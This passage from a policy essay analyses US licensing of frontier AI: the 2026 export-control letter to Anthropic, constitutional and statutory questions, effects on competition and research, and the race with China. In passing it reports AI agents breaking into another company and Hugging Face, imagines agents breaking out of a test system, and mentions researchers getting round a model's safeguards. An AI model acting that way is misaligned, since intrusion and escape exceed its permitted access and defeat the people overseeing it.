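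Ten days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the export-control letter to Anthropic. The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting its Fable and Mythos models or letting any foreign person use them, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The government did not publish the letter, but an official confirmed to Bloomberg Law that the Commerce Department had sent it (*Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026). In a statement summarised in MLex's *Anthropic says US government lifts export controls on Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic attributed the letter to a report that Amazon researchers had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic thought the flaws were minor and common to other companies' models. Because it could not check every customer's nationality at short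 notice, it switched both models off for everyone.

On 26 June, Lutnick exempted Anthropic's foreign employees and some "trusted partners" from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. The same day, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners instead of the public. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the limited release "bad news" and said the government had asked for it.

Anthropic restored worldwide access to Fable 5 on 1 July, as Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. The government had lifted the controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, but it had cleared Mythos 5 only for American organisations. Anthropic said it would coordinate with officials before widening access. A week later, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch.

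The administration says publicly that it works with companies by consent. The June order criticises "overly burdensome regulation" but also says that advanced models raise national security questions on which agencies have to coordinate. The letter to Anthropic relied on a specific danger, that foreign military intelligence services might obtain the models. Mayer Brown doubts much of the letter's legal reasoning but accepts that this fear had a factual basis in the public record.

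*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, disputes that companies have a real choice. It argues that the administration's steps together amount to a licensing regime, though no single step created one, because the White House now decides what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public may have it. After seeing what had happened to Anthropic, OpenAI could hardly treat a request as optional.

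This is true for Anthropic, which for almost three weeks needed an official licence to do something that had been legal the day before. OpenAI's case is less clear, since no law stopped it from launching GPT-5.6 to everyone, but a company that has just seen a competitor lose its two best products will probably agree to a government request. The Center also sees a "stark contradiction" between the June order and the letter. The letter contradicted what companies had reasonably understood the order to promise, but it did not legally contradict the order itself. Section 3(c) limits only what the order's own section on frontier models can authorise, and the order leaves agencies' existing powers alone.

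The system is also narrower than the licensing proposals in Congress. It controls who may use a finished model, but neither the letter nor the request to OpenAI stopped a company from training a model or having its American staff use one in-house. The argument for licensing is strongest for those two activities.

### Favouritism, and how to limit it

An official who can hold back one company's product can help its competitors. The Center for American Progress imagines a president approving a model from a company in which his family has invested while delaying a rival's, or letting one party's campaign use a new model before an election but not the other's. Nothing suggests that either has happened. But the administration reportedly completed its voluntary framework in early August and declined to publish it, so outsiders would find it hard to detect such favouritism.

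Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* found it unclear why the government had singled out Anthropic, and reported speculation that an earlier dispute was involved. In February, the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk after the two disagreed over the military's use of Claude. Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the Pentagon's punitive measures on 26 March. She found nothing in the statute to support the "Orwellian notion" that the government could brand a company a potential saboteur for disagreeing with it, according to the Washington Examiner's *Judge blocks Pentagon's punitive measures against 'supply chain risk' Anthropic* (2026).

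The ruling does not show that the June letter was retaliation. The government had a security reason for the letter and soon asked OpenAI to hold back a model too. But a regulator that has recently punished a company will struggle to persuade anyone that its next decision about that company is neutral.

Anthropic could in theory have sued for unequal treatment. In 2000, the Supreme Court allowed such a claim to proceed from a homeowner whose Illinois village had demanded a 33-foot strip of land in return for a water connection, while asking her neighbours for 15 feet. But the government wins these cases if it had any rational basis for the difference, and Mark and Scher think a developer would be very unlikely to succeed. Protection against unequal treatment would have to come mainly from the licensing statute.

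Published criteria would help most. The NSA has a good reason to keep its hacking tests secret, because developers could train models on them, but the government could publish which abilities it measures and what level triggers a restriction. If two models reached that level and officials held back only one, the restricted model's developer would have evidence to take to court.

Deadlines for the regulator are also useful, provided that missing one has the right consequence. Until 1962, a new drug could go on sale 60 days after the company applied unless the FDA objected. Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, kept thalidomide off the American market only by repeatedly finding the application incomplete, while the drug was causing severe birth defects in thousands of children abroad. Congress then required FDA approval before a new drug could be sold. If an AI regulator missed its deadline, the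 law could send the case to a judge within days instead of automatically allowing the model's release.

Appeals must be decided quickly to be useful. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued over the June letter on June 23 (The Next Web, 2026). Its complaint, described in MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026), argued that the directive went beyond the export-control statute. The government lifted the controls about a week later, which may have left the court with little to decide. Anthropic itself did not sue. A developer that will need the same officials' approval for its next model has a strong reason not to challenge them, so customers should also have a right of appeal.

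The Center for American Progress accepts that a president may sometimes need to restrict a model temporarily, but wants compulsory disclosure, access to the courts and perhaps a congressional override. However, the president who imposed the restriction could veto Congress's attempt to lift it, because the Supreme Court held in 1983 that Congress can cancel an executive decision only by passing a law in the ordinary way. It would be better for every emergency restriction to expire after perhaps 30 days unless a judge extended it. The government would then have to defend its decision even if the company was too nervous to sue.

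After the letter, Anthropic still wanted the government to be able to block unsafe deployments, but through a process set out in statute, according to *Anthropic Calls U.S. Order to Suspend Access to Fable 5* (2026).

### Whether a licence restrains speech

A prior restraint is a government ban on speech before anybody has heard it, and American courts presume that such bans are unconstitutional. A developer could argue that a release licence is a prior restraint, because models produce text and courts have sometimes treated computer code as speech. In the 1990s, Daniel Bernstein wanted to publish an encryption program he had written as a student, but export rules required him to get a licence. Two courts sided with Bernstein. The appeals court then withdrew its opinion to hear the case again, but the government relaxed the rules before the rehearing, so the case is influential but not binding.

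Mark and Scher expect courts to protect the code that engineers write to train a model, since people read and discuss it, but not the weights, which only a machine can use. The developer would answer that the weights exist to produce language, and that customers have a right to receive it. Mark and Scher largely accept this argument for a model's output, which they think courts will treat as the speech of the person using it. But the law is unsettled. In May 2025, at an early stage of a case against the chatbot company Character.AI, a federal judge in Florida was not prepared to hold that its output was speech.

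A licensing system can be constitutional even if the First Amendment applies. In 1965 the Supreme Court considered a Maryland law that required cinemas to get a censor's approval for each film. Mark and Scher draw four requirements from that case and later ones: clear standards, a prompt decision, access to a court, and a burden on the government to justify a refusal. Much the same safeguards would limit favouritism, so a statute could satisfy the First Amendment and limit favouritism with the same provisions. Courts require less when the rules don't depend on what the speech is about, but officials still need standards to guide them.

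Some safety tests do concern content, such as whether a model explains how to make a dangerous virus. A court might uphold a rule based on such a test only if the rule was narrow and served a compelling interest. The government would rely on a 2010 case in which the Supreme Court upheld a ban on teaching designated terrorist groups even peaceful skills, such as using international law to settle disputes. The Court did not require the government to prove that an attack was coming.

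Mark and Scher think help with biological weapons would fit that precedent well, but that some courts might find loss of control too speculative. In September 2025 they could still write that AI had not yet caused any destruction. After the break-in at Hugging Face, the government could show a judge a real example, though a small one.

A licence to train should be easier to defend under the First Amendment than a licence to release. Nobody is communicating with anyone during a training run, and a rule about locks, monitors or network connections does not regulate ideas. The developer's best reply is that the government can suppress speech by restricting the means of producing it. The Supreme Court struck down a Minnesota tax on large quantities of ink and paper for this reason in 1983. But that tax applied only to publishers, and in practice to a few large newspapers. A safety rule that covered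 every large general-purpose model, regardless of the views expressed in its output, would be more like a fire code for printing works.

The government would have most trouble defending a licence condition that stopped researchers from publishing their methods. To block a publication in advance, it must show something close to "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage to the nation. It persuaded a judge of this in 1979, when *The Progressive* magazine planned to print an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, but it dropped the case after a newspaper published much of the same information. A condition requiring companies to guard their own trade secrets would be easier to defend, because most of them want to do that anyway.

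### How clearly Congress must speak

Under the major questions doctrine, an agency that claims power over a question of great economic or political importance must point to clear permission from Congress. The Supreme Court applied the doctrine in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), which held that an old clean-air law did not let the Environmental Protection Agency push the country's power companies from coal to other sources. In *Loper Bright* (2024), the court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear statutes. In February 2026, it held that an emergency-powers law did not allow the president to impose tariffs, and some of the majority relied on the major questions doctrine.

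Mark and Scher have no doubt that AI licensing would count as a major question, given that private investment in AI passed $100 billion in 2024 alone. Congress has to make clear that the regulator may refuse, suspend and revoke permission, and for which activities. It can leave the technical standards to officials if it gives them a principle to follow, so the statute doesn't have to list every test for a technology that may change before the president signs the bill.

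The Sanders–Casar bill expressly creates a charter, so it would do better on this point than S. 2938, under which the Secretary of Energy would have to infer a power to refuse from the word "participate". A different problem with the Sanders–Casar bill is that judges, rather than the new department, would ultimately decide what it means to "greatly accelerate" AI research.

A regulator with clear powers could still be too slow. For a major new rule, the White House budget office can take up to 90 days to review the proposal, the public usually gets 30 to 60 days to comment, and the budget office can take another 90 days to review the final text. Together these steps can take 210 to 240 days, not counting the time officials spend writing the rule and answering comments. If training compute keeps growing at its present rate, the largest training run will be nearly three times bigger after 240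 days. A new compulsory reporting form needs its own approval, and the steps that Mark and Scher list for it add up to 268 days.

They recommend that Congress exempt AI licensing from most of this process. Agencies already skip the usual notice for about a third of rules, according to a 2012 government survey. But public comment lets small developers point out when a draft rule favours large ones. Congress could instead let the regulator issue urgent technical rules immediately, and have them lapse after six months unless they had gone through the full process. The basic grounds for refusing a licence change slowly enough to go through the full process from the start.

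### What a refused company is owed

The Constitution forbids the government from taking a person's or company's property without due process, which normally means notice, a hearing and an impartial decision-maker. A licence that a company already holds can count as property. In *Bell v. Burson* (1971), the Supreme Court held that Georgia could not suspend an uninsured driver's licence after an accident without first considering whether the driver might have been at fault. Under that precedent, a laboratory could usually expect a hearing before it lost its licence.

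If AI agents were breaking out of a test system, though, a regulator could not wait two weeks for a hearing. Courts weigh the company's interest, the risk of a mistake and the government's need to act when deciding whether a hearing can come later. Since 1908, they have let officials seize rotten food first and hear the owner afterwards. An AI regulator could therefore halt a dangerous run immediately if it held a hearing soon after. The hearing should come within days, because idle chips can cost a large developer millions of dollars a day.

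A first-time applicant has a weaker claim. In 1972 the Supreme Court decided that a Wisconsin lecturer on a one-year contract had no right to a hearing when the university chose not to renew it, because hoping to keep a job is different from being entitled to it. Similarly, spending billions on chips and staff before applying would not entitle a developer to a licence. Its claim would be much stronger if the statute required officials to approve anyone who met the published criteria, which gives companies another reason to want such criteria.

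Mark and Scher suggest licences that expire, so that no company gains a permanent entitlement. This is sensible if the term is long enough. A licence that ran out every few months would leave a developer dependent on officials' goodwill, much as Anthropic and OpenAI were in June 2026. A term of two or three years, with written reasons for any refusal to renew, would let the regulator change course without making developers so dependent on it. A company might also demand compensation for a model that it had lawfully trained but could not sell, which is another reason for the regulator to decide before the training run starts.

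### Whether existing laws could do the job

*Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a memorandum published by the Institute for Law & AI, reviewed many federal statutes that might support licensing. It concluded that they do not support a complete licensing system, though several could support part of one.

The Atomic Energy Act is the most ingenious candidate for a legal basis. It controls "Restricted Data", which includes all information about the design of nuclear weapons, even if a private person worked it out without any government secrets. A sufficiently capable model might deduce such information from public sources. The Department of Energy could then declare that models which failed safety criteria were likely to produce Restricted Data, and require a permit for them. But Congress was thinking of nuclear weapons, not AI, when it passed the Act in 1954, and a court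 that applied the major questions doctrine would probably reject this use of it. The department might also struggle to show that a developer had reason to believe its model would be used to harm the country. At most, the Act could support rules about nuclear secrets, which are a small part of what a frontier licence would cover.

The Defense Production Act lets the president collect information from industry and direct scarce materials to national defence. President Biden used it in 2023 to make companies report on large models. In theory, a president could also allocate AI chips only to companies that met safety conditions, but no president has used the power to allocate goods since the Cold War. Mark and Scher add that Congress wrote the law to secure supplies, and that using it to hold back a product would invite a lawsuit.

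The Federal Trade Commission could act against one company at a time, treating careless development as an unfair practice towards consumers and negotiating settlements with safety conditions. The government could also write such conditions into its contracts, though a developer could avoid them by giving up federal business.

Export law is the only one of these that the government has used to make an American company get permission for a frontier model, and the June letter stretched that law considerably. The department had never before treated a model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology. According to Mayer Brown, the letter relies on a power to place interim controls on emerging technologies and on a rule against exports that might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia.

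It also treated using a model over the internet as an export. The department had published opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 suggesting otherwise for cloud software. Congress was also considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests many members thought it didn't already have that power. The department had never used the rule on military intelligence to require a licence for every foreign person in the world.

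The government could reply that Congress deliberately made the statute broad because dangerous technologies appear faster than it can name them. It could add that a licence requirement for two models is much narrower than a national licensing system. These arguments might persuade a judge who had read about the models' hacking abilities. The export statute also exempts most decisions under it from the usual court review of agency action, so a challenger has to show that the department acted entirely outside its powers or violated the Constitution.

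Even if the courts upheld the letter, export law would be a poor substitute for a licensing statute. It has no safety standard for training and does not cover what a company's American staff do with a model in-house. It also generally exempts software that anyone can download, so it applies more readily to a model that its developer can still switch off than to one whose weights are already public.

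## Effects on competition, outside research and foreign developers

Even with published criteria and a fair hearing for every applicant, a licensing law could reduce the number of AI developers, because a licence costs money to get and keep. It could also cut outside researchers off from the models they study, or push work to countries without such a law. The size of these effects depends largely on where the law sets its threshold, and on whether it stops development or only attaches conditions to it.

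### One compliance bill, two developers

Much of the cost of a licence is fixed, because a company needs a safety case, a security plan and screened staff whether it trains one model or ten. Suppose, using invented figures, that a small developer spends $500 million a year and a large one spends $40 billion, roughly what Anthropic now spends on computing. The table shows what share of its budget each would pay under a flat bill, and under a bill that rises partly with company size because officials have more sites and models to check.

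| Yearly cost of the licence | Small developer ($500 million) | Large developer ($40 billion) |
|---|---|---|
| $50 million for everyone | 10% | 0.125% |
| $20 million plus 0.5% of the budget | 4.5% | 0.55% |

Relative to its size, the small developer's bill is 80 times as large as the large developer's under the flat charge, and about eight times as large under the mixed one. Waiting also hurts the small developer more. The large developer can keep selling its previous model, but if the small one has no product on sale, it spends about $42 million during each month of waiting, nearly as much as the whole flat bill.

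Supporters of licensing reply that a threshold would exempt nearly everyone. Belfield expected frontier rules to apply only to the five to ten biggest companies. He forecast in 2024 that frontier training runs would soon cost billions of dollars, more than any start-up, academic group or open-source group could raise, and that compliance would therefore be a small fraction of development costs.

That is true of a run costing billions, but the bills' thresholds are much lower. If a chip rents for $2 an hour, a run of 10^26 operations on the chips in the earlier example costs about $140 million, and one of 10^25 costs about $14 million. A $50 million licence would add about a third to the cost of the larger run and would cost more than three times as much as the smaller run itself. The reply therefore works fairly well for a law that starts at 10^26, especially one with a revenue test like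 the state laws, but poorly for the Sanders–Casar bill, which starts at 10^25.

Small developers could also compete with last year's leaders while staying below both thresholds, and so remaining exempt. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5, which the Chinese start-up Moonshot released in January 2026, took 5.8 × 10^24 operations to train. It scored 148 on Epoch's capabilities index. Grok 4, released six months earlier, used about 86 times as much compute and scored 147.

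### What licensing did to drugs, devices and reactors

For half a century, economists have measured how licensing affects drug companies. In 1962 Congress began to require proof that a new drug worked. Sam Peltzman's *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973) compared the years before and after, and found that new drugs fell from about 40 a year to about 16, a drop Peltzman attributed to the law. Some of the missing drugs may have been ineffective, although Peltzman thought few were.

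Comparing drug development before and after the law cannot separate the law's effect from other causes, such as chemists running out of easy discoveries. Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Glenn Thomas (1978) therefore compared the United States with Britain. Over the 1960s, the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and about threefold in Britain. They concluded that regulation had roughly doubled the cost of a new American drug. This design is better, but it assumes that research productivity would have fallen at the same rate in both countries without the law.

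*Regulation and Firm Size* (Thomas, 1990) found that the burden of regulation fell unevenly. Small firms' research became far less productive. The largest firms lost productivity too, but having fewer competitors raised their sales enough to compensate. Opponents of AI licensing fear that it would also weaken small firms and reduce competition for the largest.

*Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (Ariel Dora Stern, 2017) studied high-risk medical devices. The first company to bring out a new kind of device waited 7.2 months (34 per cent) longer for approval than the next company. Small firms were less likely to go first. The delay had little to do with how novel the technology was, but it shrank when the regulator published objective guidelines.

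The evidence from nuclear power, the example critics of regulation cite most, is less clear than they suggest. Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus (2016) collected the construction costs of 349 reactors in seven countries. Costs rose steeply in the United States, rose more slowly in many other places, and fell in some countries and periods. All seven countries license reactors, so licensing alone cannot explain the American increase, though the way American officials ran the system might. Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues (2020) found that more than half of the American rise between 1976 and 1987 came from "soft" costs such as supervising workers. They also found that the cost of containment buildings more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and that safety rules explained only part of that increase.

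The size of these effects probably does not carry over to AI. Drug trials take years because researchers must wait for patients to recover or fall ill, while most tests of a model take weeks. A reactor builder may have to tear out concrete when a rule changes, whereas an AI developer can usually add a monitor to its software. The findings on small firms and clear guidelines carry over better, because they depend on fixed costs and uncertainty. Uncertainty may be even worse in AI, since there are no settled standards to publish.

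### Who asks for the rules

A large company's support for licensing deserves scrutiny if licensing can raise its sales. The leading American developers have asked for limits repeatedly since September 2026. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, report that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all did so on the same day, and take this to mean that the companies do not trust themselves to control what they are making. Political Wire's *AI Giants Beg for New Regulations* (2026) quotes their column and adds the possibility that the companies want to "cement their market position and block new competitors".

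Stokel-Walker (2026) notes in *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* that the big American laboratories are warning of danger just as cheaper Chinese open-weight models reduce their commercial advantage. This timing fits a commercial motive, but it fits honest alarm about as well, because the warnings also followed a summer in which OpenAI's agents broke into another company.

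The Chinese state newspaper Global Times, in *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026), has no doubt that the calls are a plan to keep market dominance. It makes the fair point that the companies calling for a slowdown were still adding computing power and preparing to sell shares, but it is also defending their Chinese competitors.

The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, applies the theory of "bootleggers and Baptists" to AI. Baptists supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales for moral reasons, and bootleggers benefited because the bans closed their legal competitors. On this account, safety campaigners can be sincere and still help large companies get rules that suit them.

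One way to judge whether a company supports licensing for safety or for commercial advantage is to look at which other rules it will accept. Lovely, in *The Tech Industry is the Biggest Blocker to Meaningful AI Safety Regulations*, concedes that licensing might help established firms, but observes that no firm wants more liability. A developer that asks for licences while fighting liability therefore deserves more suspicion than one that accepts both. The companies' requests are hard to sort this way. Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe models, which could include its own, while OpenAI proposed tests that could not block anything. Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed*, compared the positions of five large developers and found many proposals but no clear rules. Competitors such as the Canadian developer Cohere have objected.

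*Anti-Regulatory AI* (2025) raises the opposite worry, arguing that companies use safety work, such as evaluations and alignment techniques, to steer regulators away from binding law and towards voluntary standards. If that is the main danger, a law that gives regulators real power to refuse licences is what the companies want least. Smaller firms have interests too. KQED's *AI Founders Cheer Trump’s Calls for the Industry to Police Itself* reports that founders and investors were delighted with the White House's hands-off approach in October 2026.

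A rule can profit a large company and protect the public at the same time, so a law's clauses are a better guide to its merits than the motives behind it. A law that exempted models already on sale, or required applicants to show several years' operating record, would protect incumbents and do little for safety. Fees proportional to revenue and free government testing would help new firms. Critics should also say which clauses they would accept. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) grants that complaints about the burden on small open-source developers are not exactly wrong, but warns that they "tip easily into fully general objections" to any rule.

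### Academics and open-weight developers

Few universities could pay even $14 million for one training run, so requiring a licence for large runs would hardly affect them directly. Academics depend on models that others have trained. A researcher who wants to know how a model represents a lie, or whether fine-tuning removes its safeguards, needs the weights. Access through a website is not enough, because the developer does not show customers the model's internal activity.

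Under a strict release licence, American companies would probably publish fewer of their best models. Researchers would then turn to foreign ones, as many already do. Hedlin notes in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (2026) that most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese, including Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1-Flash. These Chinese models are good enough for much safety research. The UK AI Security Institute estimated in July that the leading open-weight models were only four to seven months behind the best closed ones at hacking.

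An American law could not stop Chinese companies from publishing model weights, so its main effect might be to remove the American alternative. Hedlin wants the United States to make safer open-weight models a national priority. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes a "safe harbor", a legal shield for developers who publish weights. A licensing law could include a similar shield for models that give no serious help with weapons or hacking. It should not protect dangerous models just because a Chinese model is nearly as good, since a lead of several months gives software makers time to fix flaws.

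A ban on possession would do far more damage to research. Under the Sanders–Casar bill, a graduate student who downloaded a Chinese model to study how it deceives people might be committing a crime. Researchers need to study these models because attackers will use them against companies and hospitals. Hall writes in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety* that the models' popularity shows the limits of safeguards that developers control. At a minimum, the bill would need an exemption for registered researchers.

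Registration also has drawbacks, and the closest evidence comes from research on dangerous pathogens. M. Beatrice Dias and colleagues (2010) counted papers on anthrax and Ebola before and after the United States tightened its select agent rules in 2002, and compared them with papers on a bacterium outside the rules. The field grew, and it did not become concentrated in a few privileged institutions, which some people had feared. But authors left the field faster than before, and each paper cost two to five times as much research money. The rules may not be the only cause, because federal funding rose sharply over the same period and a sudden increase in funding can make research less efficient. An AI law that came without new research money could well make research more expensive without the field growing.

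### Visiting scientists

The national laboratories let outside researchers use their equipment. The Department of Energy runs more than two dozen "user facilities", such as X-ray sources and supercomputers, and tens of thousands of scientists visit them each year. A visitor submits a proposal, experts rank it, and successful applicants usually get their time free if they intend to publish. Companies that want to keep their results secret pay the full cost.

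A licence could require something similar of AI laboratories. If the company with 90,000 chips set aside 1 per cent, outside researchers would have 900 chips, worth about $16 million a year at $2 per chip-hour. More importantly, they could study frontier weights that they cannot access today. A licensing law with this condition might be better for safety researchers than the present arrangement.

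The comparison does not hold for publication, because an X-ray source has no product to sell and its managers have no commercial reason to suppress a visitor's results. An AI company may object strongly if a visitor finds that its best-selling model deceives customers. Companies can already cut what outsiders publish, as Anthropic did with METR's assessment. The licence should therefore let the company propose cuts only for security reasons, and let the regulator decide on them. Independent experts would also have to choose the projects, since a company would be tempted to favour researchers with whom it is friendly.

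Visits to licensed laboratories would suit planned experiments better than the unplanned tinkering that starts much research, and high security would make the visits slow. They would do almost nothing for open-weight developers, who want to build and distribute their own models. For example, a start-up that customises a published model for hospitals could not run its business through visits to OpenAI.

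### Would the work move abroad?

A company trying to escape an American licence would have to find chips elsewhere. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72 per cent of the AI computing capacity added since 2022 is in the United States and about 10 per cent is in China. Five American companies owned an estimated 71 per cent of the world's total at the end of 2025. A developer that moved abroad would probably still rent from one of these companies, and Congress could require them to check that their customers had a licence. Belfield would go further and let only licensed developers build up large stocks of advanced chips.

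Congress could also require a licence to sell a model to Americans, wherever the company had trained it. Few developers would give up the American market to avoid licensing. Researchers can move more easily than data centres, though, and a country that offered them lighter rules and a decent computing cluster would attract some. Their departure would matter most for research into training methods, which depends more on talented people than on very large data centres.

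### The race with China

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank, objected to the Sanders–Casar bill on the day the sponsors announced it. ITIF (2026) argued that China would keep developing advanced AI if the United States stopped, and that the bill would give China a strategic advantage while "doing nothing to eliminate the underlying risks". ITIF wants safety research and testing to continue alongside development.

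The last part of the objection is too strong, because a pause in America would prevent accidents in American laboratories, such as the break-in at Hugging Face, even though it would not stop a criminal from misusing a Chinese model. The argument about China's advantage is more serious, and it depends on how large the American lead is and how quickly a law would use it up.

Estimates of the American lead in AI models vary with the measure. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with a gap that has ranged from four to 14 months. Bloomberg Intelligence put the performance gap at 6 per cent in June 2026, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026), and Caixin Global (2026) reports 2.7 per cent from Stanford's AI Index. Months are the better unit for judging a delay, because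 percentage gaps depend on the scale and can look small even when models are many months apart. GPT-5.5 scores about 5 per cent higher than GPT-5 on Epoch's index, and OpenAI released them more than eight months apart.

The lead over Chinese models may be growing again. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported in late November that Chinese models might fall as much as nine months behind, under pressure from export controls and a crackdown on distillation, the practice of training a model on a stronger model's answers.

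The gap in computing capacity is much wider. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates the capacity of one of China's largest AI sites, in Inner Mongolia. Cottier and Bye counted the cooling units in satellite images, worked out how much power the buildings could use, and estimated which chips Huawei had installed. They put the site's capacity at the equivalent of about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, with a plausible range of 36,000 to 141,000. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee has about 14 times as much.

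China can still train large models. If the chips at Horinger were as efficient in practice as those in the earlier example, the site could complete the March run of 3 × 10^26 operations in about three and a half months, while Colossus 2 would need about eight days. China's shortage limits how many such runs its developers can do, how many experiments they can try first and how many customers they can serve.

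A licence would use up the American lead over Chinese developers much more slowly than a pause would. If an American company produces a new model every six months and a licence adds one month to each, Chinese developers keeping to their present pace would catch up after seven American models, or about four years. With a complete stop, they would catch up in about seven months. This estimate is crude and probably overstates how fast they would catch up in both cases, since Chinese developers learn from American models and would slow down somewhat if those stopped improving. A licence that required better security would also make American technology harder to steal. China already makes companies wait for approval before they offer a chatbot to the public, and they have still stayed close behind American developers.

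Refusing a license could still set back American research. In *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, Gul (2026) contrasts three American frontier companies with dozens of strong Chinese ones. If a regulator closed one of the three for a year, the United States would lose a large part of its frontier research, whereas China could lose any one laboratory with little effect.

### Chip controls and an agreement

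Supporters of strict licensing answer that the United States can slow China down as well. Export controls already do this to some extent. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei to produce about 4 per cent as much computing capacity as Nvidia in 2026. Memory is a major bottleneck. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's output would reach only about 11 per cent of Nvidia's even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as China could supply in 2028.

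Smugglers evade the export controls, however. Epoch's middle estimate is that they had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100 chips into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's computing capacity. The government can also loosen the controls at any time. The Council on Foreign Relations calculated that selling China three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give it more computing capacity than it could produce domestically until at least 2028. If Congress relied on export controls to protect the American lead, it would have to write them into the licensing law. Otherwise, a president could license American laboratories while allowing chip sales to their Chinese competitors.

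The other answer is an international agreement, which the Sanders–Casar bill would direct the government to seek. In a version Belfield describes, an international agency would certify each country's rules for frontier AI, and countries without certified rules could not import advanced chips. He thinks this is more practical than it sounds because many steps in the chip supply chain have only one to three companies, while goods under nuclear export controls have six to 59 manufacturers. Sanders's data-centre bill of March 2026 would similarly restrict chip exports to countries without AI safety laws.

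This gives most countries a reason to join, but China has less reason because the United States already denies it the best chips. An offer to relax chip controls in return for inspections might interest Beijing, though it would reduce the American lead. All the G20's members, including China and the United States, also endorsed principles in September 2026 that advise against creating new regulators specifically for AI, according to Forkast. If Chinese officials share the view in the Global Times, they will treat an American proposal to slow down as an attempt to stay ahead.

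An agreement with China would probably take years to negotiate. In the meantime, the United States can introduce a licence that delays American developers by a few weeks per model without China's consent, but an open-ended pause cannot last long without that consent unless Americans are willing to let China take the lead.
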